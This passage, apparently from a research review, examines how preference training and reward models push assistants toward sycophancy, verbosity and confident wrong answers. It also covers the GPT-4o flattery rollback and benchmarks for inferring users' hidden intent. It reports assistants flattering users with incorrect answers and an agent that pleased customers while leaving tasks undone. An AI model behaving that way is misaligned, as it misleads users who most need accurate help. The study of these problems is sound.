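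Das and colleagues never showed participants their scores, so people can notice the failure without knowing the final result. It may be enough to notice that the assistant isn't doing its part. The results for the impaired agents in *GAUGE* also fit this idea, since raters marked down the ones with broken messages but not the one that wrote fluently and left the work undone.

Users can also miss a failure that is in plain view. The maths tutor had shown that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, so anyone who multiplied the two numbers would have found the mistake. But people usually ask a tutor for help because they can't yet do the problem. The same difficulty arises whenever an assistant knows more than its user, for example about a contract or a medical test. Whether a failure is noticed depends on whether that particular user can recognise it, and the people who most need an assistant's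 help will often be the least able to.

The explanation is still a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. In both cases where ratings and performance rose together, the assistant helped people do a task themselves, whereas the customer-service agent did the whole job. People may be better at judging help than at judging finished work. The drone and quiz participants also rated their own experience, while *GAUGE*'s raters read about someone else's.

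An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving real customers the same agent and tasks, and varying only what they see before they rate the agent. One group would rate it right after the chat. The other would first see a page listing their current orders, where the shopper would see that one of his T-shirts was still the wrong colour. If visibility is what matters, the satisfied-but-failed rate should fall well below the overall failure rate in the second group but not in the first. Companies could make a similar comparison without new software by sending half of their satisfaction surveys after the parcel arrives.

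## How preference training rewards confident and flattering answers

Suppose the shopper with the T-shirts gives his chat a thumbs-up while one of his orders is still wrong. If the store only reads the rating, it gets a misleading statistic, but if it trains its next agent on such ratings, the agent may learn to have more chats like that one. Training can also exaggerate people's preferences, so that an assistant does something nearly every time even though raters only slightly prefer it.

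### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model takes a message and a reply and produces a number, the reward, which should be higher for replies that people would prefer. Developers train it on raters' choices between pairs of replies, because people can't rate every reply a new model will write.

To connect rewards with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form given by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

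P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If raters prefer answer A to answer B in 55 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

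A comparison records which reply the rater chose but not why. The reward model therefore gives higher scores to replies with the features that chosen replies tend to share, which may include being correct, sounding sure and agreeing with the user.

The shopkeeper insists that his price is back to €100 when it is actually €96. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' choices follow a score in which correctness is worth 1.0 and each unit of pleasing style is worth 0.6. A plain correction scores 1.0. A reply that agrees with the shopkeeper and praises him for keeping track of his prices is wrong, but its two units of style give it a score of 1.2. With a 0.2 lead, the wrong reply wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55 percent, of comparisons.

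These imaginary raters care about the truth. Given two equally plain replies, they would choose the correct one 73 percent of the time, and adding one unit of style to the wrong reply would not make them more likely to choose it. But a reply can get credit for correctness only once and can always include more praise.

### How a small preference grows

Raters who split 55 to 45 between two replies are nearly indifferent, but a system that selects the reply with the highest reward will always pick one scored 1.2 over one scored 1.0.

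Suppose the assistant gives the shopkeeper the plain correction in 80 percent of its drafts and the flattering wrong answer in the other 20 percent. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N drafts and sends the one with the highest reward. It therefore sends the wrong answer whenever at least one draft contains it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8^N.

| Drafts written (illustrative) | Chance of sending the flattering wrong answer |
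|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

Reinforcement learning builds this selection into the assistant. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving too far from the original model, weighted by a number called β (beta). In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering answer, relative to the correct one, by e^(0.2/β). Starting from odds of 20 to 80, the flattering answer rises to 40 percent of replies with β at 0.2, 65 percent at 0.1, and 93 percent at 0.05.

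In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) saw similar growth in a real model. They had deliberately trained it to mention AI in its better replies, and choosing the best of 16 drafts raised the share of replies that mentioned AI from 20 to 60 percent.

The calculation leaves out replies that are both correct and pleasing. A correct answer with two units of style would score 2.2, and selection would favour it over the other two. The assistant can easily write such a reply when the shopkeeper's sums are right, because it can agree with him, but when they are wrong, a correct reply has to please him in some other way, such as through tact. Preference training is therefore most likely to reward a wrong answer when the user is mistaken and most needs a correct one.

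### What raters reward

The example assumes that people reward style separately from correctness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites two findings that support this. Hosking and colleagues found that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are, and Sharma and colleagues found that people prefer replies that agree with them. Asking raters to put accuracy first wouldn't correct their bias toward assertive replies, because raters who mistake confidence for accuracy already think they are rewarding accuracy.

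In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from different models. An AI model judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers checked how often visitors had preferred that reply. They report a "strength" between −1 and 1, calculated by multiplying the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the replies differed on the trait.

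| Visitors favoured replies that | Strength | Visitors disfavoured replies that | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| had more structured formatting | 0.17 | were more concise | −0.09 |
| were more verbose | 0.16 | had a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| were more factually correct | 0.11 | admitted limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| gave more examples | 0.10 | refused to answer | −0.05 |
| made more confident statements | 0.10 | ended with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

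These preferences are mild. If the two replies always differed in confidence, a strength of 0.10 would mean visitors chose the more confident one 55 percent of the time, the same slight majority as in the worked example.

Visitors also rewarded factual correctness, not only style, and they may have cared about it more than its strength suggests. If one reply was more accurate in only 22 percent of pairs, and visitors chose it three-quarters of the time, the strength would still be just 0.11. However, the AI model judged which reply was more correct without a fact-check, so both it and the visitors may have judged replies to be more accurate because they were detailed and confident.

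The penalty for admitting uncertainty is small, but it discourages assistants from stating assumptions that a user, such as the Lisbon traveller, could correct.

In another dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that experts favored verbose answers only slightly less than non-experts did. They compared two sets of choices by experts, two by non-experts and one by GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

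Few people would say they want long replies from an assistant. Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of AI replies were to them, and then rated 29,347 replies on a scale from 1 to 100. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and that of factual, informative replies at 89. But when the researchers compared replies to the same message, length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with ratings. A reply that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for a reply that was one standard deviation more relevant to the message.

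Participants also thought longer replies were more factual and informative. The number of names and numbers per hundred words, a rough measure of how informative a reply is, had almost no effect on that impression. However, the median reply was only 57 words long, and at that length a slightly longer answer may have told people more. The result therefore doesn't show that they would reward padding in a thousand-word answer.

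Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. But the relative importance participants gave to the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length.

### What reward models add

Some of the bias comes from the reward model instead of the people whose choices it learned from. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to write pairs of replies that were as similar as possible except for one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. They then compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges (language models used to score other models' replies).

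People slightly preferred answers with less of these features, while reward models tended to favour answers with more. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39 percent of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness it differed in more than half.

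The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one reply contained jargon, people chose that reply 54 percent of the time. They may have preferred those replies because experts tend to use technical terms and also tend to be right. If jargon and correctness usually occur together, a reward model can't separate their effects, so it may reward jargon that adds nothing.

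Sycophancy followed a different pattern. People and reward models both chose the more sycophantic reply about half the time, while LLM judges chose it in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with LLM judges to save money could therefore end up with a more sycophantic assistant.

The human figure probably understates how much people like agreement, because the raters were judging replies to somebody else's opinion, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A rater who doesn't share that opinion has no personal reason to enjoy seeing an assistant endorse it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants read replies about their own side of a conflict and rated the agreeable ones higher.

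Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them further on pairs where the losing reply had one of the unwanted features. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic replies slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. A developer therefore needs to measure a bias in a particular reward model before trying to remove it.

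### Training on people's preferences

To find out what such preferences do to an assistant, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on the PRISM ratings and then invited the original participants back to try them. Two years after the first study, 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each of them talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which:

- a generic version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
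- the same model, trained further on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants;
- the same model, trained on those preferences but also tuned to each participant's own past ratings;
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the assistant itself and so needs no separate reward model. Participants saw one reply from each assistant, then chose the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalised to them. They rated the assistants after talking to each one.

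| Assistant | Share of first choices | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Odds of feeling most personalised, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 1 |
| Pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | 1.51 |
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 | 1.62 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from preferences that people share, since tuning to the individual added only about 1.5 points to the pooled model's rating. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without training an assistant. When they predicted which replies people would prefer, adding information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points.

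The training also made the assistants more sycophantic. GPT-5.4 scored their replies on scales from 1 to 10, and the two models trained on preferences averaged 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the other two. They also scored 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend and 0.46 points higher for specific, tailored content. Participants rewarded all three traits with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the replies. Each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for acting like a friend.

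Multiplying each trait's increase by its effect on ratings roughly estimates its importance. Specificity would account for about 2.2 rating points and sycophancy for about 1.1. By this estimate, people liked the trained assistants more for being specific than for flattering them, but the assistants did more of both. These are correlations, and Kirk and colleagues did not vary sycophancy while keeping the rest of the reply the same.

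The study gives less support to the idea that preference training makes assistants more confident. The trained models were very slightly less willing to take a clear position, and taking one had no detectable effect on ratings. This doesn't contradict the preference for confident statements on Chatbot Arena, because a person can like an assistant that states facts firmly without wanting it to take sides on abortion. Still, *PRISM-X* shows that sycophancy increased after training, whereas the evidence on confidence comes mostly from raters' choices.

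### Which assistant felt personal

Kirk and colleagues also compared felt personalisation with actual personalisation. The model trained on pooled preferences had no information about any individual, yet participants chose it as the most personalised almost as often as the model tuned to them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). After the full conversations, participants rated how likely each assistant was to know their preferences and be personalised to them. The individually tuned model scored about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one, a small but statistically significant difference.

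The assistant with a written description did worst on this question, although it was the only one whose instructions contained facts about the participant. People were less likely to choose it as the most personalised than to choose the generic model, which had no information about them. For some participants, the assistant received only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment status. For others, it also received a profile that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and stated preferences. The added profile did not make the assistant significantly more likely to feel personal.

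Participants seem to have judged personalisation largely by how much they liked a reply. They chose the same reply as their favourite and as the most personalised in 79 percent of trials, compared with about 25 percent if the choices had been unrelated. People may prefer a reply because it feels personal, but that can't explain why a model with no personal information scored so well unless they mistook generally appealing replies for tailored ones.

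An assistant can also have information about a person without using it well. The one with the written description gave the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters against 355 for the trained models, and much of its unpopularity disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. They note that larger commercial models probably make better use of such descriptions. Individual tuning also improved the replies so little that there may have been little tailoring for people to notice. Kirk and colleagues did not independently check how well each reply fitted the participant's stated wishes. The experiment therefore shows that people couldn't reliably tell which assistant had information about them, but not whether they would recognise a reply that used it well.

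### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

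The worked example shows how a change in weights can have such a sudden effect. If each unit of style were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the flattering answer would score 0.8 and lose to the correct answer's 1.0. As the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, training switches from favouring the correct answer to favouring the flattering one, even though the share of raters' choices going to the flattering answer would rise only from 45 to 55 percent.

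OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

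The tests before launch did little to catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Their response was poor evidence of safety, because the company had just trained the model to win users' approval, and a model that had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy would be expected to please test users too.

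### What developers have changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release, and to block a release over behaviour problems even if users liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the system card it published with GPT-5, OpenAI says it has made significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update that October, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update reduced undesirable replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. It also introduced new tests of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, built around cases its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI made these measurements itself, against its own standards, and they concern people in distress more than everyday errors such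 as the shopkeeper's. Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini suggest that considerable room for improvement remained, since the model resisted pressure to give wrong answers much better when instructed to than by default.

Training for a particular personality still causes side effects too. Findeis and colleagues mention an April 2026 OpenAI report on models that talked excessively about goblins because of flawed personality training.

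Chatbot Arena has also introduced ways to adjust its rankings for the formatting and sentiment of replies. Such rankings give developers a reason to please visitors, and the model that visitors rate isn't always the one people can use. In April 2025, the site tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Findeis and colleagues compared its replies with those of the public version and found the experimental version more verbose and more enthusiastic in nearly every case (strengths of 0.97 and 0.95).

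It is unclear whether OpenAI still trains on thumbs-up clicks. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that the company never said it would stop using such feedback as a reward signal. Dropping it entirely would discard useful information because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a user who didn't feel understood provided more information than one who did. A developer could therefore keep the complaints and ignore the praise. But the shopkeeper might also click thumbs-down if told that his price is €96, so someone would still have to check whether that answer was correct.

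## Testing whether a model recovers what the user meant

Checking whether an assistant understood what someone wanted is harder than checking its arithmetic, because much of what the person wanted may exist only in their head. Researchers can still test for understanding without asking whether the person felt understood. They can reword a request and see whether the answers change, hide a goal from the assistant and see whether it finds it, or compare the assistant's written account of the person's goals with the person's own.

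### Rewording the request

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) counts a model as comprehending intent if it responds in the same way to messages that mean the same thing, and in different ways to messages that mean different things. A model can answer an identical message differently each time, so responding in the same way means giving the same spread of answers.

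To measure this, they have a model estimate a number, such as a cost, many times over. They then split the variance of its answers into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

Here v is the answer, I is the intent, p is the exact wording, and E means an average. The first part measures how much the average answer changes with the intent. The second measures how much it changes with the wording when the intent stays the same. The third is the variation that remains when the model answers the same message repeatedly. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1.

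Suppose we ask a model how much two people should budget for lunch in Lisbon. We ask about a quick lunch and a long one, word each question two ways, and ask each version twice. The answers below are invented.

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick lunch | €26, €38 | €42, €54 | €40 |
| Long lunch | €46, €58 | €62, €74 | €60 |

The averages for the two lunches are €10 either side of the overall average of €50, so intent contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. For each lunch, the averages for the two wordings are €8 either side of that lunch's average, which contributes 64. Repeated answers to the same question are €6 either side of their average, which contributes 36. The total is 200, so intent accounts for 50 percent of the variance, wording for 32 percent and chance for 18 percent. The model's estimates are higher on average for a long lunch than for a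 quick one, but someone who used the second wording for a quick lunch would get an estimate of about €48, almost as much as someone who used the first wording for a long lunch (€52).

The shares also depend on how different the intents are. If we made the second meal a banquet, so that the averages were €20 above and below the middle, intent would account for 80 percent of the variation even though wording mattered as much as before. The shares are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but a single share doesn't measure how well a model understands people in general.

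Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4.1 to write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Changing a key detail, such as the income in a question about tax, gave 12 intents per question. Translating each question through a series of languages and back into English gave 10 wordings, and five models answered every version 25 times. (The paper mentions 24 questions in total, but its count of about 354,000 valid answers per model fits 24 in each of the five subjects.)

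Intent accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the answers of two small models, Meta's Llama 3B and 8B (3 and 8 billion parameters). It accounted for about 50 percent in Llama 70B and in Google's Gemma 12B and 27B, even though Llama 70B is nearly six times the size of Gemma 12B. Llama 70B was the most sensitive to intent in health and transport, and Gemma 27B in the other three subjects.

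The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. If we leave out random variation and calculate intent's share of the rest, the small models look better, but only because their answers varied so much at random that neither intent nor wording had much effect. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with an index, the harmonic mean of that share and intent's share of all variation. In the lunch example, the two shares are 0.61 (100/164) and 0.50, so the index is 2 × 0.61 × 0.50 / (0.61 + 0.50) = 0.55. The larger models score higher on the index.

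All five models are now old, and the test covers only intents that the message states. None of the wordings include the Lisbon traveller's wish for slow days, so an assistant that scheduled six sights a day for every wording would be consistent but wrong. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they measure consistency rather than correctness. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if a model gives contradictory answers to two messages that mean the same thing, at least one answer must be wrong.

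### Hiding a goal

To test whether a model can work out what a user left out, researchers need to know what that was. One way to know is to invent the user. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

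The test used 500 planning puzzles of five standard types. In each, an imaginary person had several goals, and the model saw only some of them. For example, in a puzzle about stacking blocks, the person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, while the model was told only about block 5. The model also saw the plan that the person expected the robot to follow, which was based on partly mistaken beliefs about the starting position. Steps in the plan that did nothing for the known goals were clues, because they probably served a hidden one. To get a puzzle right, the model had to list every goal and add no others.

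In a second round, the models first questioned another model, DeepSeek, which played the person and knew the goals. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B got right in each round. The instructions were otherwise identical.

| Puzzle type | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
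| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Without asking anything, Qwen found 44 to 75 percent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It found all of them, without adding any others, in 15 to 56 percent of the puzzles. Asking questions helped a lot with the blocks and hardly at all with the other puzzles. One reason is that both models became more likely to add goals the person didn't have. The share of answers with at least one invented goal rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to about 36 percent for Qwen.

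The results after questions are hard to interpret because DeepSeek was an unreliable stand-in for a person. It sometimes gave false information and at other times listed the goals, which left the models with nothing to infer. The results without questions are a cleaner measure of inference. Some puzzles also timed out, so the two rounds don't cover exactly the same set.

Other researchers hide preferences in more familiar tasks. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes TravelGym, a test in which the assistant receives a request such as "Plan a weekend trip to Paris". The request leaves out a simulated traveller's preferences about cabin class, hotel rating and cuisine.

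*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations about trips in China. The models could see a profile of each traveller but not the list of preferences the researchers had derived from it, so they had to work out what the profile implied for the itinerary. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 0.90 out of 1 for meeting explicit requirements but only 0.64 for meeting implied preferences. Across the models, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.90 for explicit requirements but only from 0.57 to 0.66 for implied preferences, so models that were much better at doing what travellers asked were hardly any better at working out what else would suit them.

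Gemini scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, group size and budget. Its lowest score, 0.39, was for comfort and pace, which is also where the assistant failed the Lisbon traveller. However, 99 percent of Gemini's itineraries broke at least one rule about pace, so the rules may be stricter than real travellers would be. The researchers couldn't check this because nobody took the trips.

### Comparing written goals

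With a real person, the most direct test is to have the assistant list what it thinks they want and compare that with a list the person wrote before seeing any reply. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) scores a related task in a way that would work here. Each item on one list can match at most one item on the other. *Precision* is the share of the assistant's items that have a match, and *recall* is the share of the person's items that the assistant found.

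Suppose the Lisbon traveller's note has five items: four days, two people, at most €900, one or two sights a day, and a long lunch every day. The traveller's message to the assistant stated only the first three. The table shows scores for four possible lists.

| The assistant's list | Precision | Recall | Unstated items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three stated items | 3/3 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% | 0 of 2 |
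| The stated items, "a full programme" and "the most famous sights" | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% | 0 of 2 |
| The stated items, one or two sights a day, long lunches and "lively nightlife" | 5/6 = 83% | 5/5 = 100% | 2 of 2 |
| The stated items and 17 guesses, two of them right | 5/20 = 25% | 5/5 = 100% | 2 of 2 |

An assistant can get perfect precision and respectable recall by repeating the user's message, so researchers should score the unstated items separately. They still need to measure precision, because otherwise the assistant with 17 guesses would look as good as the one that understood the traveller. But precision treats all wrong items alike, although "a full programme" would ruin the holiday and "the most famous sights" might do no harm. Weighting the items would help, as in *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test in which an assistant plans a trip for several people and strong preferences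 count twice as much as weak ones.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. "A relaxing and memorable trip" shouldn't match "one or two sights a day", since nearly every traveller wants the first. To catch vague lists, a researcher could score the assistant's list against notes by other people going to Lisbon. If the list matched their notes equally well, it would be no more informative than Forer's personality sketch.

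When the assistant misses an item, the transcript can help explain why. The traveller's message didn't mention pace, so the assistant lacked the information. If the message had said "we'd like to take it easy" and the assistant had still listed a full programme, it would have misread the message. If it had listed slow days but scheduled six sights, it would have understood the wish without acting on it. *BayesBench* (2026) examines this last kind of failure in medical triage by testing whether models predict better when they are told the hidden fact they were supposed to infer.

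Writing the note before the message might remind the traveller to mention pace, which would make the assistant's job easier than usual. To avoid this, the traveller could write the note just after sending the message, before the reply appears. Researchers don't seem to have run this test yet with people's own full lists. The closest study with real users is probably AttuneBench, in which people chose up to two aims for a conversation.

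### Medical advice for the public

The difference between missing information and misreading matters most when a mistake is dangerous. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in one of ten scenarios. Participants had to decide what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

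The models did far better when they received the full scenario directly than when they had to rely on what a participant told them.

| Identified at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

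The paper's abstract compares the top and bottom rows, 94.9 percent and less than 34.5 percent. The gap was much smaller for choosing the right level of care, where the models alone were right 56.3 percent of the time and participants who used them were right less than 44.2 percent of the time. Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. The abstract describes participants with a model only as "no better than the control group" on both questions.

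The middle row shows that most of the loss occurred after the conversation, rather than through the models' failure to understand. On average, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the model alone and the model in conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. People therefore often failed to pass on a correct suggestion they had already received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were right. Participants chose among them little better than chance, since 38.7 percent of the conditions they named were right.

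Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine did not.

Clear cases of misreading were rarer. Two models focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One model gave a participant a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Rewording tests are designed to detect this kind of inconsistency.

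Missing information was therefore the more common problem in this small sample, but Bean and colleagues did not assign each wrong answer to a single cause, so the counts don't give the exact share of errors due to each. A model is also partly responsible for missing information it never asked for. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors are supposed to draw out a patient's history. It cites a classic study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66.

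The participants used models from 2024, but more recent tests have found similar weaknesses. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), 11 models chose the right level of care 66.9 percent of the time when they had enough information and 33.5 percent when they didn't. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) sorted 943 failed consultations by cause. In 30 percent, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In another 40 percent, it had enough evidence but hedged or recommended general tests instead of giving a diagnosis.

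Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to people's results. These differences are a serious problem for hidden-goal tests, which usually rely on simulated users. A model that finds a simulated traveller's preferences may do much worse with a real traveller who forgets to mention half of them.

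### When people don't yet know what they want

All these tests assume that the user already has an intent to recover, but people often work out what they want during the conversation. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. One traveller said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Another had told an AI tool that he liked museums, and objected only when it scheduled four in three days. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants rejected one after a reviewer called it the noisiest they had ever been to. She might not have written "quiet" in a note beforehand, but she recognised at once that it mattered.

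Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, represent this process as a tree. A simulated user who wants a poem about an animal may have a latent preference for a pet, and more specifically a cat, but can't ask for a cat until a reply has brought up the idea of a pet. Intent becomes more specific as the conversation goes on. To check this assumption, Kim and colleagues examined conversations in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with an AI model. Only four people had truly reversed a preference. If that holds more widely, a note written in advance will usually be incomplete rather than wrong. But these were short writing tasks, and people may change their minds more often when planning a holiday over several weeks.

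Rewording tests work well even when a user's intent changes during a conversation, because the intent only has to stay the same between two versions of one message. Researchers can run the test at any point by rewording the latest message and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. But they have to interpret the results differently when a message is vague. If someone asks for "something nice to do in Lisbon", an assistant that suggests different things for each wording may be helping them find out what they like.

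Hidden-goal tests can include changes in what the user wants if the designers write them in. *Trip+* updates its hidden list of requirements at every turn, adding new ones and removing those the traveller has cancelled. This was difficult for models, and in the longest scenarios Gemini's score for fulfilling the latest request fell to 0.41 when an ambiguous message was added to earlier requirements. *DiscoverLLM* goes further by letting the assistant's replies determine which preferences in its tree the user becomes aware of. In both cases, the designers still decide in advance what the user could come to want.

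For the written-goal comparison, the traveller could revise the note after each reply, and the researcher could compare the assistant's list with the latest note. *GroupTravelBench* already requires the assistant to keep such a list and update it, for example when a traveller agrees to raise the budget from 1,500 to 1,800.

But a revised note may match the assistant's plan because the plan changed what the traveller wanted. Someone who sees an attractive itinerary with six sights a day may decide they want a busy holiday after all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence when people start with no clear direction. One of their participants said the model "knew my needs", which could mean that it had inferred those needs or suggested them.

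An experiment could distinguish comprehension from persuasion. Researchers could recruit travellers whose first notes all ask for slow days, then randomly show each of them either a slow or a busy itinerary. If those who saw the busy itinerary then rewrote their notes to ask for more sights, the assistant would have persuaded them, and the new match between note and itinerary wouldn't count as comprehension.

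## What clarifying questions do to understanding and to checking

A *clarifying question* is one that an assistant asks before answering, to learn something the request left out. Asking the Lisbon traveller "Would you like full days or slow ones?" could have prevented a plan with six sights a day. Besides informing the assistant, the exchange is a form of grounding, because it gives both sides evidence that they agree. But a traveller who sees that the assistant has got the pace right may also assume that it has got the budget right.

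### How often models ask

Early chatbots rarely asked clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. They counted "grounding acts", which are clarifying questions, follow-up questions and simple acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 percent of their messages, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 percent. It never asked one in the support or persuasion conversations.

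Preference training may be partly responsible. In one preference dataset that Shaikh and colleagues examined, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. The longer they trained an open model on this data, the less its grounding acts matched people's.

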